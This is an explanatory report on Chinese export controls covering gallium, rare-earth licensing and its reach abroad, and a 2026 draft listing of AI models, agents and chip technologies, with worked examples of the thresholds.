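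But American gallium consumption has not fallen, so most of the modelled damage has not occurred. China stopped selling to the United States but kept selling to other countries, and American companies paid more to buy the metal elsewhere. The $3.4 billion figure is therefore a poor estimate of what Announcement No. 46 cost the United States. It also leaves out the foreign-made chips and devices that Americans could no longer buy if factories abroad ran short of the metal.

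### Why a small market can do large damage

American companies used 19.7 tons of gallium metal and compounds in 2022, which cost about $8 million at the average import price of $404 per kilogram. The American semiconductor industry shipped $58.7 billion of goods in 2021, and the 7% that needs gallium was worth about $4.1 billion. Each dollar of gallium therefore went into roughly $500 of products.

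If the price of gallium rose to 2.6 times its old level, buying the same amount would cost about $13 million more, or 0.3% of the value of the products that use it, which chipmakers could easily absorb. If 39.5% of the gallium were unavailable and every product needed a fixed amount, companies would lose about $1.6 billion of sales, more than a hundred times as much.

This simple calculation exaggerates the contrast because companies would save scarce gallium for their most valuable products, and because it omits the $186 million of gallium arsenide wafers they also imported. Counting the wafers lowers the ratio from about 500 to 21. Even so, the USGS model, which includes the wafers, attributes only 6% of the gallium loss to higher prices and the rest to missing supply. Nedal Nassar, the model's lead author, told Semiconductor Today that losing access to minerals that make up a fraction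 of a product's value can cause billions of dollars in losses. A stockpile costs little by comparison. In 2023 the Pentagon had a stockpile of germanium but none of gallium, according to United Nations University.

### What a licence does that a ban does not

Licensing let China stop sales to the United States without admitting it. In August 2024, a year after the last shipments, MOFCOM still said that its mineral controls targeted no country and that it would approve exports that met the rules. If the US government wanted to object, it had no published ban to cite, only applications that had never succeeded.

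Chinese officials can also adjust the pressure from month to month and from country to country. Early in 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan and security, China stopped sending gallium and germanium to Japan. *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* (Nurmamat, 2026) reports that gallium sales resumed four months later and that Japan, the only foreign buyer in May, received 6,000 kilograms that month. Germanium exports remained suspended. In August, Taiwanese optics and chip equipment companies complained of slow deliveries of germanium and quartz, and some lost orders while they waited, according to *China strategically slows exports of critical materials used in semiconductor fabrication* (Tom's Hardware, citing Nikkei). All the complaints came from Taiwan, which suggests that China was slowing deliveries selectively, though delays elsewhere may have gone unreported.

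Licensing also makes it harder to prepare for the next cutoff. Companies that expect a ban can stockpile first, as they did in July 2023. But once each shipment needs a named user and a purpose, they cannot easily buy Chinese metal just to store it.

The ban added a public threat, a penalty for resale through third countries, and a concession China could offer in negotiations. China could suspend the ban without giving up much because it still decided through licensing whether any gallium could go to the United States, and no gallium went there for a year.

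Unpredictable licensing also has a downside for China. A manufacturer that cannot tell whether next month's shipments will total 15 tons or three kilograms has good reason to pay more for a supplier elsewhere, even during a truce.

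## How far do the 2025 rare-earth controls reach outside China?

China's current rare-earth licensing rules apply when goods leave China. A wider package, announced in October 2025, would also have required foreign companies to get Chinese licences for some goods that they made outside China and sold to one another. China suspended the package before most of it took effect, and the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027.

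### The April 2025 controls

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on imports from most countries, MOFCOM and the customs administration began requiring licences to export seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) covers them as metals, alloys, oxides and other compounds. It also covers sputtering targets, the pieces of metal from which chipmakers deposit thin films on wafers. Neodymium itself is not listed, so the announcement covers samarium-cobalt magnets but only those neodymium-iron-boron magnets that contain terbium or dysprosium.

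The controls don't target any particular country. A seller applies to MOFCOM with the same documents as a gallium exporter. The seller must then state in the customs declaration whether the goods are controlled and give their control code. If customs officers doubt the answer, they hold the goods while they question it.

This power to hold goods matters most for magnets. A neodymium magnet with dysprosium looks the same as one without it. The announcement gives reference customs codes for the metals, oxides and targets but none for the magnets, and it sets no minimum dysprosium content. A customs officer therefore cannot tell from the customs code whether a magnet needs a licence, and sellers of uncontrolled magnets may have to prove that theirs don't need one.

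Products made with the magnets, such as motors, loudspeakers and headphones, do not need an export licence, but simple magnet products such as rings do, according to April 2025 MOFCOM guidance reported in SMM's *China Issues FAQs Clarifying Control Scope of Rare Earth Dual-Use Items* (2025). A foreign manufacturer that could not get magnets could still buy finished motors from China, which gave it a reason to move motor production there.

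### Magnet exports and factory stoppages

Chinese customs recorded about 2,600 tons of rare-earth magnet exports in April 2025, roughly half of the March total. In May exports fell to 1,238 tons, 74% less than a year earlier, of which only 46 tons went to the United States. Exports then recovered to about 3,200 tons in June, 5,600 in July and 6,100 in August.

Carmakers ran short of rare earths within weeks. Ford closed the Chicago plant that builds its Explorer for a week in May, and Suzuki stopped making most versions of the Swift in Japan. In early June CLEPA, the association of European car-parts suppliers, reported that several production lines in Europe had shut down. By its count, Chinese officials had approved about a quarter of the hundreds of licence applications filed since April.

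It is hard to judge how much of this was deliberate. Exports recovered after American and Chinese negotiators met in London in June, which suggests that officials had been holding licences back. But MOFCOM can take up to 45 working days to review an application, so one accepted in the first week of April could have waited until mid-June. The ministry was also handling a surge of applications from exporters who had never needed a licence before. The customs totals also include uncontrolled magnets, some of which probably sat in port while officers checked what was in them.

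Whatever the cause, car factories stopped within two months for lack of a part that costs very little compared with a car.

### The October 2025 package

On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM issued six more announcements, four of them jointly with the customs administration. The table draws on Pillsbury's summaries and the text of the announcements.

| Announcement | What it controls | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
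| No. 55 | Synthetic diamond powders and crystals, diamond saws and grinding wheels, and some equipment for making diamond | 8 November 2025 |
| No. 56 | Equipment, spare parts and raw materials for producing rare earths | 8 November 2025 |
| No. 57 | Holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium, and products containing them | 8 November 2025 |
| No. 58 | High-performance lithium batteries, cathode and artificial-graphite anode materials, and the means of making them | 8 November 2025 |
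| No. 61 | Certain rare-earth goods that foreign companies ship between countries outside China | 9 October 2025 for Chinese-made goods, 1 December 2025 for foreign-made ones |
| No. 62 | Rare-earth technology and technical help | 9 October 2025 |

Like the April controls, Nos. 55 to 58 apply to exports from China. No. 57 would have raised the number of rare earths under licence from seven to 12, out of 17. No. 56 covers what a competitor would need to build its own refinery. Its Chinese text, issued by MOFCOM (商务部, 2025), specifies acid-resistant roasting kilns by length and diameter, and separation tanks by mixing-chamber volume.

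MOFCOM justified the two rare-earth announcements, Nos. 61 and 62, on security grounds. According to SMM's *Ministry of Commerce* (2025), it said that foreign organizations had passed Chinese rare earths to military users, sometimes after processing them, and that others had illegally acquired Chinese rare-earth technology. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) reports that a spokesperson also presented the package as a response to a US rule of 29 September that extended American controls to affiliates of listed companies.

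### Foreign goods under Announcement No. 61

No. 61 was MOFCOM's first detailed account of how it would use its power over foreign-made goods under Article 49 of the 2024 regulations, according to Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025). The rule applies to exporters outside mainland China, including those in Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

An annex to MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025, CSET translation) lists the goods in two parts. Part 1 covers 13 materials: the seven metals controlled in April, four alloys, and the oxides of dysprosium and terbium. Part 2 covers products: samarium-cobalt magnets, neodymium magnets with terbium or dysprosium, sputtering targets, and "parts, components, and modules" that contain the listed magnets.

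Under clause 1(a), the de minimis rule, a foreign-made Part 2 product needs a Chinese licence if Chinese-origin Part 1 materials make up at least 0.1% of its value. Each dollar of listed Chinese material brings a product worth up to $1,000 under control. A dysprosium target is mostly dysprosium, and a magnet containing the metal is usually well above 0.1%, so the threshold matters mainly for parts and modules.

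Clause 1(b) resembles the foreign direct product rule. It covers any item in the annex that a foreign plant makes with Chinese technology for mining, separating or smelting rare earths, making magnets, or recycling. It sets no percentage threshold. In the Chinese original, 商务部 (2025), "originating in China" describes the technology, though the CSET translation reads as if the rare earths also had to come from China. A German magnet containing Australian dysprosium would therefore need a licence if its maker used a Chinese process. The clause doesn't specify how much Chinese technology triggers the licence requirement, or whether a process that the plant bought ten years ago counts.

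Clause 1(c) covers listed goods made in China when a company abroad ships them to another country. Buyers of licensed Chinese goods already had to promise not to pass them on without permission, so this clause added the least of the three. It was also the only one to take effect, and it applied for about four weeks.

Exports to China are exempt from all three. A Japanese magnet maker could supply a motor factory in Suzhou without a licence but would need one to supply a factory in Vietnam. Squire Patton Boggs found it unclear whether a sale within one country counts as an export, but the form MOFCOM attached for notifying buyers requires a licence only for shipments to another country.

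Under clause 7, a Chinese exporter of Part 1 materials must give its customer a notice about the rules. The customer must give the next recipient a similar notice that states the Chinese share of the product's value, and so on down the chain. CISTEC (2025), a Japanese centre that advises companies on trade controls, expected these notices to be a considerable burden. They would also help MOFCOM trace where Chinese metal goes abroad.

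### A worked example of the 0.1% rule

The figures in this example are invented. A Dutch company makes a motor module that sells for $2,000 and contains $3 of listed Chinese dysprosium. The dysprosium is 0.15% of the module's value, so the company needs a Chinese licence to ship the module to Taiwan.

The company then builds the module into a chipmaking machine that sells for $200 million. The machine would reach the 0.1% threshold only if it contained $200,000 of listed Chinese material. That would take about 67,000 such modules, costing $133 million, or two-thirds of the machine's price, and no real machine is likely to come close. The same module may therefore need a licence when sold as a spare part but not when sold inside the machine. A chipmaker could then buy the machine without a licence but depend on MOFCOM to approve the spare parts that keep it running.

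The annex supports this result but leaves several points open.

- **Whole machines.** Part 2 lists parts, components and modules, but no finished machines. On a literal reading, a complete machine is exempt whatever it contains. But the notice form extends control to each "independently usable" item with more than 0.1% of controlled Chinese content, and does not mention Part 2. A $5,000 robot with $10 of dysprosium, or 0.2%, could be exempt under the annex and controlled under the form. Mayer Brown advises companies to apply the form's test.
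- **Parts inside machines.** MOFCOM has not defined "independently usable". If a motor module meets that description even after installation, the machine might need a licence because of it.
- **Motors.** The April guidance exempts motors that leave China. No. 61 has no such exemption, and a motor seems to be a component that contains a listed magnet. A motor made in Shenzhen could therefore leave China without a licence, while a Dutch motor with the same Chinese dysprosium would need one to leave the Netherlands. Clause 1(c) might even require a licence to resell the Shenzhen motor from the Netherlands to Taiwan.
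- **Prices.** The announcement does not specify whose price to use for the metal. If dysprosium cost three times as much in Europe as in China, the $3 in the module would be $1 at the Chinese price. The share would then be 0.05%, and the module would be exempt.
- **Materials that count.** Neodymium, the main rare earth in these magnets, is not in Part 1, so companies would leave it out of the calculation. Yttrium metal is in Part 1 but yttrium oxide is not. A foreign plant that buys Chinese oxide and turns it into metal might escape the rule, depending on where MOFCOM considers the metal to originate.

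MOFCOM gave exporters an email address to write to if they were unsure, but it suspended the rule before the parts that raise most of these questions took effect.

### Refusals and case-by-case reviews

Clause 2 directs officials to refuse, in principle, any application to supply a foreign military. The December 2024 ban applied only to the American military. MOFCOM has not clearly defined "foreign military users", according to CTILS's *Chambers Global Practice Guides* (2026), so a company that sells bearings to both an airline and an air force cannot be sure how MOFCOM would classify it.

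Under the same clause, MOFCOM normally refuses companies on the restricted list or the watchlist, along with any subsidiary or branch in which they hold at least 50%. If a listed American company owns 60% of a factory in Mexico, MOFCOM would normally refuse the factory too, even though the factory itself is not listed. If the company owned only 49%, the factory could apply like any other buyer. The American rule of September 2025 also uses a 50% threshold, and it adds together the stakes of several listed owners. No. 61 does not specify whether MOFCOM would do the same.

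This is much harsher on watchlist companies than the 2024 regulations, which let exporters supply them under single-item licences. MOFCOM has also lengthened both lists since it wrote No. 61. If the rule took effect again unchanged, it would apply to subsidiaries of the 40 Japanese entities and ten American companies that MOFCOM listed in June 2026.

Under clause 3, officials also refuse goods that could be used for weapons of mass destruction, terrorism or military purposes, or to improve "potential military capabilities". Clause 5 exempts emergency medicine and disaster relief, but the exporter must report the shipment by email within ten working days.

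Clause 4 applies directly to AI hardware. Officials decide case by case on goods for the following purposes:

- Developing or producing logic chips, the kind that process data, at 14 nanometres or below.
- Developing or producing memory chips with 256 or more layers.
- Making the production equipment, test equipment or materials for either kind of chip.
- Researching and developing AI with potential military uses.

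The 14-nanometre threshold covers every leading AI processor. The layer count measures flash storage chips, so the clause does not obviously cover the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside those processors. The American controls on China of October 2022 set similar thresholds, at 14 or 16 nanometres for advanced logic chips and 128 layers for flash.

CTILS lists these chip and AI uses among those for which MOFCOM generally refuses applications, but the announcement itself requires case-by-case review, with no presumption of approval or refusal. That would have let MOFCOM approve magnets for a Korean chip factory while refusing or delaying them for a Taiwanese one, and decide differently on the next application.

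Clauses 3 and 4 overlap for AI. Research on AI with potential military uses gets a case-by-case review, but goods that might improve a country's military potential face refusal. A general-purpose model that can write code, find software flaws and analyse images could fit either description, and MOFCOM would choose which clause to apply.

### Technology and technical help

No. 62 requires a licence to export technology for mining, separating, smelting or recycling rare earths, or for making magnets. It also covers the know-how to assemble, adjust, maintain, repair and upgrade the production lines. Drawings, process settings and simulation data count as technology.

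China's Technology catalogue has included rare-earth technologies since 2001. No. 62 also brought them under the Export Control Law, so a Chinese citizen needs a licence to share them with a foreigner in any country, including through teaching, joint research, consulting or employment. A Chinese engineer who took a job at an Australian refinery would need a licence to use these technologies there.

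The announcement also covers goods and services that are not on any control list. For example, a Chinese company needs a licence to sell an ordinary pump if it knows that the buyer will use it to process rare earths abroad. Chinese citizens and organizations also need a licence to give such projects substantial help of any kind. Technology already in the public domain, basic research and ordinary patent applications are exempt, but anyone who publishes controlled technology without permission can face penalties.

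Chinese help has mattered to foreign producers before. MP Materials, the American company that runs the Mountain Pass mine in California, developed the mine in 2017 with support from the Chinese company Shenghe Resources, according to The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements*. A new producer would have to do without such a partner or ask MOFCOM to approve one.

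The United States had used the same method against China in October 2022, when it barred American citizens and residents from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence. Many American engineers left Chinese chip companies within days. MOFCOM could expect similar compliance, because most of the people No. 62 restricts live in China or have families there.

### How the American rules compare

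Geopolitechs' *China's New Restriction on Rare Earths* notes that commentators called No. 61 China's version of the foreign direct product rule. Its design is close to that of the American rule, but the thresholds and the range of goods differ.

Under the American de minimis rule, a foreign-made product generally comes under US control once controlled American content exceeds 25% of its value, or 10% if it is going to a heavily sanctioned country such as Iran. A few products, including some chipmaking machines, have no minimum. The $2,000 motor module would need more than $500 of controlled American content to pass the usual threshold, while $2 of listed Chinese material is enough under No. 61.

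The comparison makes the Chinese rule look broader than it is. American controls cover thousands of items, and any of these counts as controlled content if it would need a licence for the destination. Under clause 1(a), only 13 materials count, and only in magnets, targets and parts that contain the magnets. China needed a very low threshold to control motors at all, because these materials are cheap compared with the products they go into. A 25% threshold would have exempted almost everything except the magnets and targets themselves.

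The American foreign direct product rule reaches further than clause 1(b) in one respect, because it can cover a chip made with American software or machines even if the chip contains nothing American. Almost every advanced chip factory uses both. Clause 1(b) refers only to technology, so a magnet plant that bought Chinese furnaces but developed its own process might not be covered. The main versions of the American rule, however, apply only to certain buyers, destinations or uses, such as Huawei or supercomputers in China. No. 61 requires a licence for exports to every country except China, whoever the buyer is. Mayer Brown notes that it covers many commercial goods regardless of their military value.

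### Could MOFCOM enforce the rule abroad?

A foreign company that shipped motors without a Chinese licence would risk a fine. MOFCOM could collect the fine if the company had a subsidiary, factory or bank account in China. It would have trouble collecting from a company with no assets there, because courts rarely enforce another country's penalties. Dutch customs officers also would not stop a shipment to Taiwan for lack of a Chinese licence.

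Detection would be difficult too. A laboratory can measure how much dysprosium a magnet contains, but refining removes most of the impurities that might show where the dysprosium came from. MOFCOM would depend on the notices that companies pass along the supply chain, its own licence records and tip-offs, all of which become less reliable with every resale.

A motor maker that ignored No. 61 would mainly risk losing its supply. MOFCOM could put it on the restricted list or quietly deny its suppliers licences. A company that still bought its magnets from China would probably comply even if it thought the rule unlawful, because the 2025 stoppages showed how quickly a factory runs out of them.

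American enforcement abroad works similarly. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 after Washington extended its foreign direct product rule, because TSMC needed American machines and software. The largest fine under that rule, $300 million in 2023, was for Seagate, an American disk-drive maker that had kept selling to Huawei. Washington also benefits from the importance of the dollar and from allies who often help with investigations. China has no comparable network of governments willing to check shipments on its behalf.

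MOFCOM would therefore have the most power over firms that buy from China every month and have factories there, as most large carmakers and electronics companies do. It would have much less power over a magnet maker with Australian ore, European customers and no business in China, even if that company used a Chinese process and clause 1(b) plainly applied. The rule would weaken as foreign companies found other suppliers.

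MOFCOM would also need enough staff. In spring 2025 it struggled with, or chose to delay, licences for exports from China alone. No. 61 would have added applications from factories around the world, with the Chinese version of each document being authoritative. MOFCOM promised to grant licences for applications that met the rules and to introduce measures to make licensing easier. Without those measures, ordinary trade would probably have faced long delays, including trade with countries China had no wish to punish.

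### What applies until 10 January 2027

On 7 November 2025, MOFCOM's Announcement No. 70 suspended all six October announcements until 10 November 2026 (商务部, 2025). Nos. 55 to 58 had been due to take effect on 8 November 2025, and the first two parts of No. 61's clause 1 on 1 December, so none of these ever applied. On 9 November 2026, MOFCOM extended the suspension by two months while it negotiated a longer trade deal with Washington, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). MakhanaMornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) confirms that the extension covers the same six announcements and repeals none of them.

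MOFCOM has separately paused its ban on dual-use exports to 16 American entities that it put on the restricted list on 4 April 2025, the same day as the rare-earth controls. It extended the pause by two months from 10 November 2026, and exporters can apply for licences to supply these entities during that time, according to 凤凰网's *商务部：暂停实施2025年第21号公告的相关措施2个月* (2026).

The April 2025 controls remain in force. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that exporters still needed case-by-case licences for the seven rare earths as of December 2026. According to Pillsbury, the February 2025 licence requirement on tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium products is also valid.

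Some rules that apply abroad are also still in force. Anyone in any country who passes Chinese dual-use goods to the American military remains liable under the December 2024 ban. In January 2026 MOFCOM introduced a similar ban for Japan, covering military users and anyone else who would help increase Japan's military strength, according to the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026). A Dutch company can sell its motor module to a Taiwanese chipmaker without asking Beijing, but it would break Chinese law if it resold Chinese dysprosium magnets to an American missile factory.

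If the pause ends without another extension, the six announcements will apply again as written. Their original start dates have all passed, and MOFCOM has not said whether companies would get a new transition period. CTILS advises companies to use the pause to trace their Chinese materials and check who owns their customers.

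## How does China restrict the export of algorithms and AI models?

China restricts exports of AI technology mainly through its Technology catalogue, which is separate from the dual-use list. Companies need a licence to export technologies the catalogue lists as restricted and may not export those it lists as prohibited. In August 2020 MOFCOM and the science ministry added the kind of algorithm that chooses videos on TikTok to the catalogue. In October 2026 they proposed adding the largest AI models.

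### Recommendation algorithms and TikTok

In the revision of 28 August 2020, the first since 2008, the ministries listed as restricted several speech technologies and "personalized information push service technology based on data analysis". That phrase describes software that uses records of what people have watched, read or bought to choose what to show them next.

In December 2021 The New York Times published a simplified version of TikTok's method from an internal document. For each candidate video, the software estimates how likely the user is to like it, comment on it and play it, and how many seconds the user will watch. It multiplies each estimate by a value that the company has set, and adds up the results:

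score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

Suppose the company values a like at 3, a comment at 5, a second of watching at 0.1 and a play at 1 (invented figures). For video A, the software predicts a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a comment, 20 seconds of watching and a 90% chance of a play, for a score of 3.25. For video B, it predicts a 4% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a comment, 30 seconds of watching and an 80% chance of a play. Video B scores 4.02 and comes first because of its longer predicted watch time.

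Anyone can copy the formula, but the model that makes the estimates is much harder to replace because ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, trained it on the behaviour of hundreds of millions of users. A buyer who got the app without the model would have to train a new one and risk losing viewers in the meantime.

The listing came two weeks after President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Xinhua that ByteDance should consider suspending the sale talks. ByteDance promised to follow the new rules and applied for an export licence in September. It then negotiated a partial sale to Oracle and Walmart that would have let Oracle inspect the source code but left the algorithm with ByteDance. American courts blocked Trump's separate ban on the app, and the sale never closed.

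In April 2024 the US Congress gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's US business or lose its American app stores and hosting. The law also barred ByteDance from cooperating with the new owner on a recommendation algorithm after the sale. TikTok told a US court that the Chinese government had made clear it would not let ByteDance sell the recommendation engine. After returning to office, Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement. The two sides came close to a deal in early April 2025, but Trump said China backed out because of his new tariffs.

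American and Chinese negotiators agreed on a framework for TikTok in Madrid in September 2025. Wang Jingtao, deputy head of China's internet regulator, said that it included licensing the algorithm and other intellectual property, and that the government would review the technology export under Chinese law. The deal closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15% of a new American joint venture, and ByteDance kept 19.9%.

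ByteDance kept ownership of the algorithm and licensed it to the joint venture, which retrains it on American users' data in Oracle's cloud. The venture also protects those data and moderates content, while TikTok's global business kept advertising, marketing and e-commerce in the United States. The companies have not published the licence, so it is unclear whether the venture will get later improvements to the algorithm or what would happen if ByteDance ended the agreement.

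China therefore kept much of what the 2020 listing seemed designed to protect, though it is harder to judge how much the listing contributed. ByteDance did not want to sell, the courts stopped Trump's first attempt, and in 2025 he chose not to enforce the law. But the catalogue gave Beijing a legal reason to refuse any deal that included the algorithm, and every later buyer had to plan around it. The listing let Beijing block the sale of one company's asset, but it did not stop Americans from using TikTok. Their access was interrupted only briefly, in January 2025, because of American law.

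### Meta's attempt to buy Manus

In 2026 China stopped another sale, that of the company behind the AI agent Manus, without using the catalogue. An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using other software. Manus attracted wide attention in spring 2025, and its Chinese developers moved their headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December Meta announced that it would buy the company. The price was $2 billion to $2.5 billion, according to the Chinese news magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026).

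Several Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. MOFCOM said in January that it would examine whether the deal complied with the rules on export control, technology exports and outbound investment. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks, part of China's economic planning agency, used a different set of rules to prohibit the purchase and order the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement and was independent again.

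The catalogue did not list AI agents by name at the time, which may be why the government turned to investment review. That review came late, after the company had moved abroad and found a buyer. 荣 argues that the case pushed the government to act earlier. New rules on outbound investment, which cover what companies and their owners do, took effect on 1 July 2026. The catalogue proposal, which specifies the technologies they must keep, followed in October.

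### What the October 2026 draft would list

Chinese officials had been considering limits on AI exports for months. In July 2026 they discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). RANE's *china beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced ai models* (2026) reports that they were considering controls on both closed models and those whose weights anyone can download. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run.) Officials also discussed treating leaks of model technology as an offence under the National Security Law and restricting the funding of AI start-ups.

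The proposal of 16 October 2026, Announcement No. 48, is narrower than that. It would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine, according to the official text, 商务部 (2026). In a question-and-answer statement the same day, a MOFCOM spokesperson said that 14 of the 40 would be prohibited and 26 restricted.

Three of the AI entries on the prohibited side are:

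- **Models trained on core data.** This entry covers large models that a company trains on China's "core data" and then offers as a service. China's Data Security Law uses that term for data that bear on national security, the main lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests.
- **Agents for sensitive government work.** These are high-performance agents that mainly serve critical information infrastructure, the defence industry or core government affairs.
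- **Malware technology.** This is AI that writes malicious code and keeps altering it, which can help the code escape detection.

The restricted entries cover much more of commercial AI. The limits below come from 荣 and from Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which explains the draft's annex item by item.

| Technology | When it would need a licence |
|---|---|
| Large models | Any one of: at least 10^26 operations in training; at least 2 trillion parameters; a global top-ten rank |
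| Agents that plan | Chains of at least 20 subtasks, with 80% accuracy in dividing up the task and 90% success on the subtasks |
| Agents that work in teams | At least 60 at once, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent, with 85% consistency |
| Agents that use tools | At least 200 outside tools, with 90% accuracy in choosing them and 90% success in combining three or more |
| Chip design | Processors at 14 nanometres or below, advanced packaging, and some memory and flash designs |
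| Computing clusters | Technology for connecting and running more than 10,000 AI accelerators |

An operation here is one addition or multiplication during training, and parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, mostly its weights. The top-ten test uses mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. A separate condition restricts models trained on "important data", a wider and less sensitive category than core data.

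The controls would cover an agent that meets any one of the three agent rows. The draft has a separate test for agents that make fast decisions in changing conditions, which must control at least ten units with a delay of 200 milliseconds or less, beat 90% of people at standard games, and either plan at least 20 steps ahead or work in groups of ten or more. 荣 connects this test with military technology, but notes that game-playing systems from Tencent and NetEase already beat more than 99% of human players. The decision engines behind these games might need an export licence, even though the games themselves could be exported freely.

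The draft treats chips similarly. The spokesperson said that the controls do not cover products made with the listed technologies. A Chinese company could therefore sell finished AI processors abroad but would need a licence to sell the design. MOFCOM used the same 14-nanometre limit in the suspended rare-earth rules to decide which foreign chip factories need a closer review. In the catalogue, the limit applies to China's own designs, including those of Huawei and Cambricon.

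### Which uses abroad would need a licence

A restricted model needs a licence only when the technology itself leaves China. A foreign customer who uses a model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another, receives only the answers, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. The spokesperson said that using a model through an API, a website or an app is not a technology export.

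The table applies the draft and the spokesperson's explanations to a hypothetical Chinese developer with a closed model of 2.4 trillion parameters.

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access to a German bank by API, app or website | No licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' phones | No licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers in Frankfurt | Can get an automatic licence |
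| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Automatic licence |
| Installs the model on the German bank's own servers | Ordinary licence |
| Sells the rights to the model to a foreign company | Ordinary licence |

A company must still file for an automatic licence, but MOFCOM promises to issue it almost as soon as it receives the filing. Chinese companies could also get one to build and run their own computing centres abroad, have foreign factories manufacture their chips, do joint research with foreign resources or help set international standards. The exception for foreign factories matters because a chip designer has to give the factory the design to get a chip made.

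The draft would not control technology already in the public domain, for example through open-source release or academic papers. This would exempt many of the best-known Chinese models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, below the limit, but ranks in the global top ten, according to 荣. The draft would not restrict it because DeepSeek has published its weights under a permissive licence. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters and is closed, so it would not be exempt.

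Model weights that are already public are exempt from the export controls, but publishing the weights of a new restricted model counts as an export and needs an automatic licence. Once the developer has published the weights, the German bank can download the model and run it on its own servers without asking permission. The ordinary licence therefore matters mainly for closed models.

Automatic licensing is a small burden on developers, but MOFCOM would learn from it which restricted models companies were about to release. The ministry could also revise the rules later so that open-source releases no longer qualify for automatic licensing. Developers would then need permission to publish their best models.

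### What applies already

The list is still a draft, but since 16 October companies have had to register with MOFCOM before they export any technology on it. The duty also covers exports that were under way but unfinished on that date. It lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. According to 商务部, a company must register when:

1. it transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad;
2. it licenses technology from China for use abroad;
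3. the owner or actual controller of technology in China becomes a foreign entity;
4. MOFCOM tells it to register.

The company reports who will receive the technology, where it is going, what it is for and how much the deal is worth. It must also judge for itself whether its technology is on the list. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026), said the duty goes beyond ordinary technology transfers and could affect cross-border investments and corporate deals.

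The third condition closely fits the Manus case. If its technology met the limits for agents, a company that moved that technology into a Singapore parent would have to register then, before any American buyer appeared. Registration would not stop the move, but it would give officials time to use their other powers.

Registration also differs from a licence because it does not require MOFCOM's approval. The duty to register covers every technology in the annex, including those that the ministries propose to prohibit. The text therefore appears to let a company register one of those technologies and export it before the ban takes effect, though other laws on data and state secrets would often prevent this.

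On 23 October, a week after the duty to register began, the developer MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had finished registering the open-source release and overseas licensing of several recent and forthcoming models, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). The procedure therefore does not seem to have delayed the company for long.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November 2026. Token Runner found no final or amended version on the ministry's website on 28 October, and none appears to have followed by early December. In the two previous revisions, the ministries adopted a December 2022 draft almost a year later and a January 2025 draft that July. At a similar pace, the AI entries would take effect between spring and autumn 2027.

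### Would the limits catch the strongest models?

The Chinese draft follows an American rule on two central points, the limit of 10^26 operations and the exemption for published weights. The Biden administration issued that rule in January 2025. It would have required licences to export the weights of closed models above the limit, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

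Many Chinese models are probably well below the compute limit, because American controls have left their developers with fewer advanced chips. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each active parameter and each token, where a token is a short piece of text. Kimi K2, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2025, had 1 trillion parameters but used only 32 billion of them for any one token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

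6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations,

or about 3% of the limit. A model with twice as many parameters and the same design would need about 260 trillion tokens to reach 10^26, some 17 times as many as K2. This leaves out the later stages of training, which have grown, but they would have to be enormous to close the gap.

The parameter limit would have more effect. The draft names no models, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, according to *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026). Parameter counts are easy to check when a company publishes its weights, but they are also easy to keep down. A developer could avoid the rule by stopping at 1.9 trillion and using its computing power for longer training instead.

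The third condition, the ranking test, covers a strong model however its developer made it. Any one condition is enough to trigger the rule, so this test covers most of what the other two miss. It also makes the rule hard to predict, because public evaluations rank models differently and a developer starting to train a model cannot know where it will rank a year later. A model can also drop out of the top ten within weeks as competitors release better ones, and it can then be exported freely if it is under the other two limits.

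This approach suits a government that wants to protect its lead, and the spokesperson said the ministries would remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced. It is less suited to a safety rule, because if the ten best models could all write dangerous malware, the eleventh probably could too.

### Safety measure or bargaining chip?

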